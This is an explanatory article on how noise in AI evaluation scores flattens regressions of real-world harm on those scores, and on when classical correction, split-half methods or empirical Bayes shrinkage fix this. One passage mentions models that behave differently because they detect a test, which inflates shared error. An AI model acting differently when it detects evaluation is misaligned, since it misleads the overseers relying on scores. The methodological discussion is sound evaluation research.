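# Shrunken AI evaluation scores as predictors of real-world harm: when empirical Bayes corrects attenuation and when it does not

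## Why a noisy evaluation score understates the link to harm

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or outside researcher runs on a model, usually a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. It may measure what the model can do, such as finding a security hole in software, or what it tends to do, such as complying with a request for hateful text. Each model normally gets a single score, often the share of tasks it passed. People who decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model treat that score as a hint of what will happen in real use.

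To measure how well evaluation scores predict harm, an analyst can regress harm on scores, which means recording each released model's score and its rate of harmful incidents after release, then fitting a straight line through the points. The slope of the line is the difference in harm rate associated with a one-point difference in score. Random noise in the scores makes the slope too flat, and with a short evaluation it can come out at less than half its true size. Shrinkage, a technique that pulls each score toward an average, corrects the slope when all the scores are equally noisy but can fail when some are noisier than others.

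In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fitted lines of this kind to the company's own models, as a baseline for a different forecasting method. For each category of forbidden content, the line related two quantities, both on a logarithmic scale: the share of unsafe answers a model gave to prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and the rate at which the same content appeared in ChatGPT traffic. They fitted each line to three past models and used it to forecast the rate for a fourth. For hateful content, the three models gave unsafe answers to 11.7, 15.9 and 2.1 percent of the evaluation prompts, and the rates in real use were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000 assistant turns. Three points are too few to estimate a line reliably, and we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the scatter comes from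 noise in the scores.

### The score and the property behind it

The score, X, is the raw evaluation result. The latent property, μ, is the true capability or tendency that the evaluation is meant to measure, and no one observes it directly. For example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. In this case, μ is the model's average success rate over the whole pool, and X is an estimate of that rate from the questions drawn.

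A model's score depends partly on luck, both in which questions are drawn and in how the model answers them, because most models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two rival models. The noise, e, is the difference between a model's score and its latent property. The noise variance, σ², is the variance of the score around the latent property, and it can differ between models.

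With enough tasks and runs, noise in this sense averages out and the score settles on μ, but systematic error remains, and the algebra of noise does not account for it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models rank on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks (published evaluations that many developers share). Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. An analyst could therefore add enough questions to BBQ to remove all the noise and still have a precise measurement of something other than bias.

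### The slope an analyst would like to have

Suppose for a moment that the latent property were visible. The analyst would then regress the outcome Y, the harm rate, on μ itself:

Y = α + βμ + η

Here α is the line's height where μ is zero, and η is the part of a model's harm rate that the line does not capture. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, define the true slope β as the covariance of Y and μ (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of μ. This makes β the slope of the best straight-line prediction of Y from μ, even if the true relation is not a straight line.

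β also describes an association between harm and the property, and does not by itself show that the property causes harm. If more capable models also attract more users with bad intentions, β includes the effect of those users, so a developer who trained a model to be slightly less capable could not count on the drop in incidents that β would suggest. Chen and colleagues, whose examples concern teachers and students, allow a causal reading only under further assumptions about how students end up with teachers. A causal reading of β would need similar assumptions about how users end up with models.

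### Where the flattening comes from

In practice the analyst has X = μ + e and regresses Y on X, which gives the naive slope. A least-squares slope with one predictor is the covariance of the outcome and the predictor divided by the variance of the predictor, so the derivation needs only Cov(X, Y) and Var(X).

Two assumptions about the noise do the work. It averages zero at every level of the latent property, and it has no connection with η. The covariance is then

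Cov(Y, X) = Cov(α + βμ + η, μ + e) = β Var(μ)

because every term that contains e drops out, and η is uncorrelated with μ by the definition of β. The variance, on the other hand, keeps the noise:

Var(X) = Var(μ) + average σ²

Dividing the first by the second gives

naive slope = β × Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²) = λβ

The fraction λ is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance across models that comes from the latent property. It lies between zero and one, so the naive slope has the right sign but is too close to zero, a bias statisticians call attenuation. Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, derives the same limit from the sums in the least-squares formula. Neither derivation requires the noise to be normally distributed.

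The assumption about η can fail when the score and the harm rate come from the same data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a teacher whose quality score and later student outcomes are measured on the same class, so a lucky class raises both. Similarly, an analyst might grade one batch of conversations and use it for both the score and the harm rate. A bad batch would then raise both, and the slope could be too steep.

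Some models that score far above average are as capable as their scores suggest, and others drew a lucky set of tasks. That luck doesn't affect incidents after release, so the group's harm rate reflects its average latent property, which is closer to the overall mean than its average score is. Likewise, some models that score far below average were unlucky, so that group's average latent property is also closer to the mean. On a scatter plot of harm against score, the noise spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, which flattens the fitted line. If the scores were pure luck, high and low scorers would have the same average harm and the line would be level.

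Noise in the harm rate, unlike noise in the score, does not flatten the slope. Suppose each model's incident count is off by a random amount unrelated to its score. Some points move up and others move down, equally at every score, so the average harm rate at each score stays the same. The extra error becomes part of η, and neither Cov(Y, X) nor Var(X) changes. However, the points scatter more widely around the line, so the analyst needs more models to estimate the slope with the same precision.

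### A hypothetical example with 20 tasks

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an evaluation tests models on dangerous tasks, and the latent property μ is a model's pass rate over an unlimited pool of such tasks. Across models, μ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so Var(μ) = 0.01. The true slope β is 20 incidents per 100,000 conversations per unit of pass rate, or 2 more incidents per 100,000 conversations for each ten-percentage-point increase.

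Each model gets its own random draw of tasks and either passes or fails each one. For a model with true pass rate p and n tasks, the noise variance is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error that Miller gives for pass/fail questions. The average of p(1 − p) across these models is 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.10²) = 0.24. With 20 tasks, the average noise variance is 0.24/20 = 0.012, which is more than the property's own variance of 0.010. Reliability is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.012), or about 0.45, so the naive slope is about 0.9 incidents per ten points when the true slope is 2.

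The models that passed 14 of their 20 tasks scored 0.70, but their true pass rate averages only about 0.59. As a result, they cause about 1.8 more incidents per 100,000 conversations than the average model. Someone who knew β and took the scores at face value would expect 4 more.

| Tasks per model | Average noise variance | Reliability λ | Naive slope, per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0120 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
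| 156 | 0.0015 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00024 | 0.98 | 1.95 |

The middle row uses the task count from a real set of safety tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. The testers had 156 tasks for each combination of model and language, and they warned that a difference of two percentage points in pass rate amounted to about three tasks. With a test of that length, the slope in the hypothetical example would shrink by about 13 percent.

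The twenty-task example is deliberately noisy, and many published evaluations are much less so. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, compared the standard error of each benchmark's scores with the spread of scores between models. Even the worst-case standard errors were 13 to 25 percent of that spread. Squaring those figures gives the noise's share of the variance, roughly 2 to 6 percent. Reliability is therefore about 0.94 or higher, provided that the standard errors capture all the noise.

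Reliability also depends on which models the analyst compares, because it is a share of the spread between them. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use the same ratio for numbers that researchers compute from trained models, again as a share of the spread between the things compared. If the analyst in the example kept only the leading models, and their true pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the same mean, the same 20 tasks would have a reliability of about 0.17. The naive slope would fall to roughly 0.3 per ten points, even though the test and the true slope had not changed. This matters for AI because the models of most concern often perform similarly.

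Adding tasks raises reliability, with diminishing returns. Multiplying the number of tasks by K changes a reliability of λ to Kλ / (1 + (K − 1)λ), a formula that Li and Ni apply to repeated runs. In the original example, reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes about 216 tasks.

### What a flattened slope is still good for

Attenuation often matters little to an analyst who only wants to know whether the property is linked to harm at all. Sørensen remarks that if the naive slope is already significantly different from zero, the larger true slope usually would be too. But a flat line through scores from 20 tasks each is poor evidence that a dangerous capability is harmless, because a real link would also have looked fairly flat.

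The naive slope is the right one for making the best straight-line guess at a new model's harm rate from a 20-task score alone, because a line fitted to 20-task scores already allows for their noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may care more about how well a feasible measurement predicts the outcome than about the true slope. But the line suits only scores about as noisy as those used to fit it. If the new model has a 1,000-task score, the old line will predict less than half the difference in harm that such a score warrants.

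The simple result also changes when the regression includes other predictors, such as a model's size or its number of users. If the analyst knows those controls without error, Sørensen notes, the formula applies to the part of the score that the controls do not explain. The attenuation can then get worse, because the controls remove some of the real differences between models but none of the noise. If model size accounted for half the variance of the latent property in the example, the reliability of the remaining part of a 20-task score would be 0.005/0.017, or 0.29. When a control is also measured with error, the direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Random measurement error*, which uses examples from heart disease research, explains that the estimated relation may then be weaker, stronger or unchanged, depending on how the variables are related.

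Psychologists met this problem first. In 1904, Charles Spearman split an observed test score into a true score and an error, and proposed using parallel tests to measure reliability. According to Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, Spearman argued that the weak correlations between simple mental tests and school performance owed more to poor measurement than to a weak underlying relation, and he corrected them for unreliability. The equivalent correction for a slope is to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores.

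## Correcting the slope by subtracting the noise

The naive slope is too flat because its denominator, the variance of the scores, contains noise as well as real differences between models. An analyst who knows the average amount of noise can take it out again:

β = Cov(Y, X) / (Var(X) − average σ²)

The proof of this classical correction uses the same two steps as the attenuation formula. Noise doesn't change the covariance of harm and score, which is β Var(μ), but it adds its average variance to the variance of the scores. Subtracting that average from the variance of the scores makes the estimated slope β Var(μ) / Var(μ), which is the true slope β.

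In the example with 20 tasks per model, the covariance of harm and score is 20 × 0.010 = 0.2, and the variance of the scores is 0.022. The naive slope is 0.2/0.022, or about 9 incidents per 100,000 conversations per unit of pass rate. Subtracting the average noise variance, 0.012, from the denominator gives the true slope, 0.2/(0.022 − 0.012) = 20.

### What the correction needs

The noise must average zero whatever a model's latent property and harm rate, but its variance can depend on both. In the example, the noise variance is 0.0125 for a model that truly passes half of all such tasks and 0.008 for one that passes 80 percent. The formula uses only the average noise variance, so the variance can differ between models. The correction therefore doesn't need precision independence, the condition that a model's noise variance is independent of its latent property and, given that property,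 of its outcome. Chen and colleagues recommend it over regression on shrunken scores for this reason, and add that it doesn't require normally distributed scores either. *A Linear Errors-in-Variables Model with Unknown Heteroscedastic Measurement Errors* (2023) sets out the version for several noisy predictors. That version also has weak requirements, namely finite variances and a noise variance for each unit.

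The average noise variance is hard to estimate well. If the analyst in the example estimated it at 0.006, half its true value, the corrected slope would be 12.5. If the analyst overstated it by a third, at 0.016, the slope would be 33. Overstating the noise is more dangerous than understating it, because the slope grows ever faster as the denominator approaches zero.

For pass rates there is a simple estimate. A model that passes a share X of n independent tasks gets an estimated noise variance of X(1 − X)/(n − 1). To see that this is right on average, take a model with true pass rate p. Over repeated draws of tasks, X² averages p² + p(1 − p)/n, so X(1 − X) averages

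p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n

Dividing by n − 1 makes the estimate equal the true noise variance, p(1 − p)/n, on average. With 20 tasks, dividing by n would understate the noise by 5 percent, and the corrected slope in the example would be 18.9. The estimate for a single model can still be far off. For instance, a model that passes all 20 tasks gets an estimated noise variance of zero. But the correction uses only the average over models, where these errors tend to cancel.

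The noise estimate fits the example, where each model draws its own tasks. On most benchmarks, every model answers the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. This shared error doesn't add to the variance between models, so subtracting it removes too much from that variance and makes the corrected slope too steep.

### Splitting the evaluation in two

An analyst can also correct the slope without a formula for the noise. The analyst divides the tasks at random into two halves and scores each model on both, which gives X1 = μ + e1 and X2 = μ + e2. If the luck in one half is unrelated to the luck in the other, the only thing the two scores have in common is the latent property, so Cov(X1, X2) = Var(μ). Since Cov(Y, X1) = β Var(μ) as before,

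β = Cov(Y, X1) / Cov(X1, X2)

Each half of the example has only 10 tasks and a noise variance of 0.024. The covariance between the halves is still 0.010, so the slope is 0.2/0.010 = 20. Economists call X1 an instrumental variable for X2, meaning a variable that is correlated with the true value of X2 but not with its error.

The formula wastes some data by leaving X2 out of the numerator. Using the full score X there instead gives the same answer on average with less noise. The result is the classical correction in another form, since Cov(X1, X2) equals Var(X) minus a quarter of the variance of X1 − X2. The analyst is therefore estimating the noise from how much the halves disagree. This also works when all the models answer the same questions. If one half happens to be harder for every model, the difference shifts equally for all of them and its variance doesn't change.

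The slope depends slightly on which random split is used. Averaging Cov(X1, X2) over many splits reduces this dependence. Chen and colleagues describe a version that removes it entirely by using the average of all the other observations as the instrument for each observation. This gives exactly the same result as subtracting an estimated noise variance. When every model has the same number n of pass/fail tasks, that estimate is X(1 − X)/(n − 1), as before.

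### When each unit has only one measurement

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, develop a split-sample method for a harder case, in which each document has only one noisy score from a language model or other classifier. Because a single score can't be split, they divide the documents at random into two groups, match each document in one group with the most similar text in the other, and use the match's score as the instrument.

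The method requires errors that average zero given the text and are independent across documents. The split and the matching must not use the outcomes, and the standard errors rely on using each match only once. The errors may differ in size. A document's error may even be related to its own outcome, because the instrument comes from a different document.

In simulations with a true slope of −2, ordinary regression estimated too flat a slope, and adding documents did not fix this. With 20,000 documents and medium noise, its typical error (the root mean squared error over 500 runs) was 0.68, against 0.17 for the split-sample estimate. With 5,000 documents and little noise, ordinary regression had the smaller error, 0.18 against 0.25, because there was little bias to remove and the matches were imperfect. The split-sample method failed when one random disturbance affected the scores of all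 documents. At medium noise, its typical error was then 0.92, close to ordinary regression's 1.01.

They also reanalysed two published studies. One related the language of more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments to the reactions they drew. Speeches on topics more typical of women drew less applause, and the correction strengthened that coefficient from −0.100 to −0.138. The size of the change depended on the matching. For reactions of any kind, the coefficient went from −0.066 to −0.067 when they matched speeches on 200 summary dimensions, but to −0.114 when they used 50. The other study found that Chinese firms facing more political risk spent more on a state anti-poverty campaign after 2015. With controls, the correction raised the coefficient from 0.016 to 0.021, but its standard error rose from 0.003 to 0.007, partly because half the observations had become instruments.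 The corrections moved the coefficients in both studies away from zero, as expected if noise had attenuated them. However, the change in the second study is smaller than the corrected standard error, and no one knows the true slope in either study.

Evaluations are better suited to splitting than these documents are. Each model answers many tasks, so the analyst can split each model's tasks instead of matching models. A close match for each model would be hard to find among only 30.

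### Errors that both halves share

Splitting removes only the errors that differ between the halves. If the same grader marks both and is lenient toward one model's style, that model's two scores are too high by the same amount. A model's two scores also share an error if it saw the benchmark during training or behaves differently because it detects the test. Shared errors like these count in Cov(X1, X2) as real differences between models. If they had a variance of 0.005 in the example and were unrelated to μ and to harm, the split-half slope would be 0.2/0.015, or about 13. Subtracting X(1 − X)/(n − 1) would not remove them either. An error that shifts every model's score equally does not affect the slope, because it changes neither the covariance nor the variance.

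Prompt format can have this effect. Li and Ni compared two small language models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no solved examples, and 16.6 points lower when it contained two. If a test used only one of these formats, its two halves could agree closely, and comparing them would not reveal that the other format reverses the ranking.

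An analyst can turn some shared errors into noise by changing other things between the halves besides the tasks, such as the grader, the wording of the instructions and the day of the run. Li and Ni did something similar when they correlated two measures of how hard images are to classify. They took each measure from a different training run, because the errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same run. These changes don't help if a model recognises both halves as tests.

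### Standard errors

The corrected slope is less certain than the naive one because it also depends on an estimate of the noise. Chen and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample of models. From 30 models, the analyst draws 30 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each model's harm rate, score and noise variance together. The analyst then computes the corrected slope for that sample, starting from the raw covariance and variance, and repeats the process several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting slopes gives the standard error. If many of the models come from a few developers, the analyst should draw whole families of models, since related models are not independent evidence.

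Computing the noise correction once and then treating it as exact can make the slope's standard error too small. *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* (Deeb, 2021) studies a related shortcut in research that regresses pupils' later earnings on a prediction of their teacher's effect on test scores. In a simulation, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true slope only 72.4 percent of the time. Standard errors that allowed for every step raised this to 94.2 percent, and in data from North Carolina schools they were 37 to 70 percent larger than the usual ones. Deeb suggests several solutions, including bootstrapping the whole analysis from the first estimate onward. Standard software also needs some care, because commands that compute the same corrected slope can use different methods for its standard error. *Recommendations about estimating errors-in-variables regression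 in Stata* (Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2020) compares two such commands.

### Why a small number of models causes trouble

With 30 models, the sample variance of the scores has a standard error of about 0.022 × √(2/29), or 0.006. The denominator of the corrected slope is therefore 0.010 give or take 0.006. If the covariance stayed at 0.2, the slope would be about 48 with the denominator one standard error low and about 13 with it one standard error high. The covariance tends to move in the same direction as the variance, which offsets part of this swing. But even if harm tracked the latent property perfectly, the standard error of the corrected slope would be about 7.5 by the usual large-sample formula, against 1.8 for the naive slope. The correction is still worthwhile here because the naive slope is off by 11.

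The denominator is sometimes zero or negative, which leaves the corrected slope undefined or gives it the wrong sign. Li and Ni give the exact probability of this for normally distributed, equally noisy scores. Their formula gives about 2 percent for the example, and about 28 percent for 30 leading models whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of only 0.05. With tests this short, the correction would be close to useless to an analyst interested only in frontier models.

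Denominators just above zero are worse in one respect, because they produce enormous slopes that look legitimate. Tsukuma (2018), in *Estimation in a simple linear regression model with measurement error*, notes that the corrected slope converges on the true one as the sample grows but has no finite moments. Its average over repeated samples does not exist, because rare values are too large. Li and Ni proved a similar result for corrected correlations, and estimating the reliability from separate training runs did not remove the problem. When they applied the textbook correction to two difficulty scores within each of 100 image classes, 70 classes had corrected correlations above one in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation.

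Maximum likelihood, which estimates all the unknowns jointly, can also be biased in small samples. In simulations with 40 to 200 observations, *Improved maximum likelihood estimators in a heteroskedastic errors-in-variables model* (2009) found that the bias was substantial in the smaller samples, though a further adjustment removed most of it.

### Keeping the denominator away from zero

The usual remedy is to subtract a little less. Fuller (1980), in *Properties of Some Estimators for the Errors-in-Variables Model*, modified the correction so that its moments are finite and it behaves better in small samples. Cheng, Schneeweiss and Thamerus (1998), in *A Small Sample Estimator for a Polynomial Regression*, adapted the idea to curved relationships. For a straight line, their version caps the subtraction at the part of Var(X) that harm does not explain, because noise in the scores can't account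 for any of the variance that the scores share with harm. Subtracting more would imply that the line explained more than 100% of the variation in harm.

Suppose the 30 scores happened to have a variance of 0.0125 and a correlation of 0.6 with harm. Subtracting 0.012 would leave 0.0005 and multiply the naive slope by 25. Harm explains 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variance, so the cap on the subtraction is 64 percent of 0.0125, or 0.008. With the cap, the denominator is 0.0045 and the correction multiplies the naive slope by 2.8, compared with the right factor of 2.2 in this example. If harm and score were barely correlated, the cap alone would not keep the denominator away from zero, so the method also reduces every subtraction by a small fraction, which approaches zero as the number of models grows. In the simulations of Cheng and colleagues, the unmodified correction sometimes varied wildly,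 and the fully modified version usually had the smallest spread.

For split halves, the denominator is a covariance, and a different adjustment works. *Unbiased Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Known First-Stage Sign* (2015) describes a form of Fuller's estimator for a single instrument. The analyst multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by the original denominator, which makes the new denominator a square. Adding the original denominator's sampling variance to this square keeps it above zero but pulls the estimate toward zero. To offset part of that pull, the analyst adds the sampling covariance of the original numerator and denominator to the new numerator.

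Li and Ni correct more cautiously, and sometimes not at all. Their rule first tests whether the reliability is distinguishable from zero. If it isn't, the analyst reports the uncorrected figure and labels it as uncorrected. If it is, the analyst divides by an upper confidence limit for the reliability instead of the estimate. The rule was designed for correlations but also works for slopes. In the 20-task example, the analyst would divide the naive slope of 9.1 by about 0.63 and get about 14. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the rule led to no correction 87 percent of the time and did no better than never correcting. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

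These remedies give a more stable estimate, but the data may still be compatible with a wide range of slopes. An analyst can find that range without division by keeping each candidate slope b for which Cov(Y, X) − b(Var(X) − average σ²) is not distinguishable from zero. Li and Ni tried this type of interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, for correlations. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, out of a possible 2.

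Longer tests help more than any of these adjustments. If harm again tracks the property perfectly, increasing the tasks per model from 20 to 156 reduces the standard error of the corrected slope for 30 models from about 7.5 to 1.7. Reaching the same precision with 20-task tests would require nearly 600 models.

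## What shrinkage does to a score and to a slope

To use shrinkage, the analyst pulls each model's score toward the average of all the models, then runs an ordinary regression of harm on the adjusted scores. The classical correction instead keeps the original scores and changes the denominator of the slope. Economists often use shrinkage this way when they study teachers, schools or hospitals, and Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, describes the adjustment as a three-step recipe.

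### Building a shrunken score

The first step is to estimate each model's score X and its noise variance σ², with the same pass-rate formula as before.

In the second step, the analyst uses the scores of all the models to estimate the distribution of the latent property across them. The average score, m, estimates the property's mean. The variance of the scores minus the average noise variance estimates Var(μ), which is the same subtraction as in the classical correction. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of an unknown quantity are likely. The method is called "empirical Bayes" because the analyst estimates this prior from the data instead of choosing it.

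The third step is a weighted average of the model's own score and the mean:

shrunken score = wX + (1 − w)m, where w = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + σ²)

Shrinkage barely moves a precise score but moves a very noisy one most of the way to the mean. If the noise and the latent property are both normally distributed, the shrunken score is the posterior mean, the average latent property of models with that score and that much noise. Walters notes that the formula is useful even when the prior is not normal, because it is still the best straight-line prediction of the latent property from the score.

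In the example with 20 tasks per model, the mean is 0.5 and the weight is 0.010/0.022, or 0.45. A model that passed 14 tasks has a raw score of 0.70 and a shrunken score of 0.59. For pass/fail tasks, we can also get the shrunken score by adding imaginary tasks. If the true pass rates follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between zero and one) with the example's mean and variance, the posterior mean is the pass rate after adding 24 imaginary tasks, 12 of them passed. For this model, that is 26/44, or 0.59. Every model gets the same imaginary tasks, so every model has a weight of 20/44, even though scores are noisier for models near 50 percent than for models near 80 percent.

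### Less error on average, more for unusual models

The average squared error of a raw score in the example is the noise variance, 0.012. Shrinking multiplies this error by the reliability, which reduces it to 0.0055, so the typical error falls from 11 percentage points to about 7.

This average combines models that shrinkage helps with models that it hurts. Shrinking reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it also pulls every score toward 0.5, even when the model's true pass rate is far from 0.5. A model with a true pass rate of 0.80 has a shrunken score that averages 0.64, and its typical error rises from 9 points to 17. In the example, shrinkage gives a worse estimate for any model whose true pass rate is more than about 17 points from the mean. Fewer than one in ten models are that far from the mean. But if the evaluation tests for a dangerous capability, they include the most capable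 models, and shrinkage makes those models look safer than they are.

In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that the average improvement doesn't depend on having the right prior. Suppose that at least three models have normally distributed noise with the same known variance. Choose any fixed target m, and shrink all J scores toward it by the factor

1 − (J − 2)σ² / Σ(X − m)²

The expected squared error, summed over the models, is then lower than for the raw scores, whatever the true values are. This holds even when the target is far from all of them, in which case the sum in the denominator is large, the factor is close to one, and the scores barely move. For 30 models like those in the example, a bound from Walters puts the total error at about 0.18 or less, compared with 0.36 for the raw scores.

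The guarantee applies only to the total error across all the estimates. Walters jokes about an economist who shrinks the elasticity of labour supply, the return to schooling and the link between parents' and children's incomes toward one another. The theorem permits this, but it's hard to imagine a decision that depends on the combined error of the three estimates. A regulator who screens 30 similar models has good reason to care about total error, but a developer deciding whether to release one unusual model may not.

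Shrunken scores also vary less between models than the true pass rates do, while raw scores vary more. In the example, the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, the raw scores 0.148 and the shrunken scores 0.067. If all three were normally distributed, about 2 percent of models would have a true pass rate above 70 percent, but about 9 percent would have a raw score above 70 percent and only 0.15 percent would have a shrunken score that high. Walters recommends the estimate of Var(μ) from the second step for questions about the spread itself.

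### Why equal noise gives the right slope

Suppose every model has the same noise variance. The weight is then the reliability λ for all of them, and the shrunken score is S = λX + (1 − λ)m. The second term is the same for every model, so it affects neither the covariance with harm nor the variance:

Cov(Y, S) = λ Cov(Y, X)

Var(S) = λ² Var(X)

Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of harm on shrunken scores:

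Cov(Y, X) / (λ Var(X))

The reliability is (Var(X) − σ²) / Var(X), so λ Var(X) equals Var(X) − σ². The slope is therefore

Cov(Y, X) / (Var(X) − σ²)

This is the classical correction. The two methods give the same number in samples of any size if the analyst uses the same estimates of the variance and the noise in both. Chen and colleagues also note that the methods agree when the noise is equal.

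In the example, shrinking the scores by a factor of 0.45 raises the slope from 0.9 to 2 incidents per ten points. Models that passed 8 tasks and models that passed 12 have raw scores 20 points apart, and their harm rates differ by about 1.8 incidents on average. Shrinking doesn't change the harm rates, but it moves the scores to 0.455 and 0.545, which are 9 points apart. A difference of 1.8 incidents over 9 points is 2 per ten points.

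Shrinkage also has the same weakness as the classical correction in small samples. If the estimate of Var(μ) is close to zero, the shrunken scores bunch together and the slope becomes very large. An analyst who replaces a negative estimate with zero gives every model the same shrunken score and can't fit a line at all. The James-Stein factor is slightly safer because, like Fuller's modification of the classical correction, it corrects a little less. For 30 models whose scores have an average squared distance of 0.022 from 0.5, the factor is 0.49, which gives a slope of 18.5 instead of 20.

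Moving every score toward the mean by the same proportion can't add information about harm, so it doesn't change the correlation or R² (the share of the variation in harm that the line explains). If harm tracked the latent property perfectly, the correlation between harm and score in the example would be 0.67 and R² would be 0.45, both before and after shrinking. To get the correlation with the latent property, an analyst has to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability.

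For the same reason, standardising the shrunken scores cancels the correction. Researchers often report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), for instance, reports the effect of capability on demand for AI models this way, as 1.85 with its own capability index and 2.05 with one from the research organisation Epoch AI. In the example, an increase of one standard deviation in the latent property goes with 2 more incidents per 100,000 conversations, but an increase of one standard deviation in either the raw or the shrunken scores goes with only 1.35 more. Multiplying the corrected slope by the estimated standard deviation of μ gives 2.

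### Why the remaining error is harmless

Shrunken scores still contain errors, so it may seem odd that they give the right slope. The reason is that these errors have a different relation to the predictor. A raw score equals the latent property plus noise, so high raw scores tend to include good luck. After shrinking, the latent property equals the shrunken score plus a leftover error v, and v is uncorrelated with the shrunken score. Substituting S + v for μ in the regression gives

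Y = α + βS + (βv + η)

The remaining error becomes part of the regression residual. Like noise in the harm rate, it widens the scatter around the line but does not bias the slope.

Chen and colleagues trace this argument to a 2005 study of teachers by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren. They point out that it requires both the leftover error v and η to be uncorrelated with S. With equal noise, S is a linear function of X, and both conditions hold. When the weights differ between models, S also depends on each model's noise variance, and either condition can fail. Chen and colleagues found no earlier work that mentioned the condition on η. They quote Angrist, Hull and Walters, who wrote in 2023, without this qualification, that shrinkage corrects measurement error in such regressions. In a 2024 chapter, Walters derives the result for equal noise and warns about unequal noise in a footnote.

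Other fields used the same idea much earlier. Biostatisticians replaced error-prone measurements with Stein estimates before fitting a regression, and found that this gave a consistent slope when the noise was normal with a known variance. Psychologists faced the same problem with factor scores, which estimate a trait such as anxiety from questionnaire answers. One standard type, the regression factor score, is shrunken, and another, the Bartlett score, is not. The usual practice of estimating two traits separately and then regressing one set of scores on the other performs badly. The slope is correct when the predictor is a regression score and the outcome is a Bartlett score, because shrinking the outcome would flatten the slope.

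### One weight for every model

The proof needs a single weight for all the models, but it doesn't need them to be equally noisy. An analyst can replace σ² with the average noise variance and shrink every score by

λ = (Var(X) − average σ²) / Var(X)

The same algebra then gives the classical correction for unequal noise. Walters suggests this common-weight shrinkage when noise variances differ, and notes that it works even if a model's noise is related to its latent property.

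Suppose half the models in the example were tested on 20 tasks and the other half on 156. The average noise variance is then 0.0068, the common weight is 0.60, and the naive slope is 11.9 per unit of pass rate. Dividing the naive slope by the common weight gives the true slope, 20.

But common-weight shrinkage estimates each model's pass rate poorly. Individual-weight shrinkage would multiply the distance from the mean by 0.45 for a model tested on 20 tasks and by 0.87 for one tested on 156. Using 0.60 for both shrinks the first score too little and the second too much. Individual weights give the most accurate score for each model, but those scores are not always safe to use as predictors because the weights can bias the slope.

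Common-weight shrinkage can also make the slope estimate less precise. Walters notes, as do Chen and colleagues, that a regression on individually weighted scores has a smaller standard error if precision independence holds. Without such an assumption, more elaborate shrinkage, such as a more flexible prior, can't improve on the classical correction in large samples. Chen and colleagues prove that every well-behaved estimator that is valid under their basic assumptions behaves like that correction as the sample grows.

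### Estimating, forecasting and learning the slope

Shrinkage is most useful for estimating the latent properties of the models themselves. In the example, the highest of the 30 raw scores would typically be about 0.80, but the model that earned it would have a true pass rate of about 0.64 on average. Shrinkage accounts for the luck that helped put that model first. It changes the ranking only when the weights or targets differ between models, for example when a model with a high score on a short test falls behind one with a slightly lower score on a long test.

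The naive line needs no correction when it is used to forecast a new model's harm from an equally noisy score. Correcting the slope and also shrinking the new score gives the same forecast, but doing only one of the two introduces an error. The table gives the forecast for a new model that passed 14 of 20 tasks, in extra incidents per 100,000 conversations compared with the average model.

| Slope used | With the raw score, 0.70 | With the shrunken score, 0.59 |
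|---|---|---|
| Naive, 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Corrected, 20 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The second method, which uses the corrected slope and the shrunken score, has an advantage when the new test has a different length. If the new model scored 0.70 on 1,000 tasks, its score would get a weight of 0.98 and the forecast would be 3.9 extra incidents, compared with 1.8 from the naive line.

The true slope matters when the question is about the property rather than one particular test. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether hacking skill or persuasive skill has the stronger link to harm, and the hacking test has 20 tasks while the persuasion test has 1,000. If both skills had the same spread between models and the same true slope of 2 incidents per ten points, the naive slopes would be about 0.9 for hacking and 1.95 for persuasion, so hacking would look less than half as strongly linked to harm because its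 test was shorter.

### AI scores that are already shrunken

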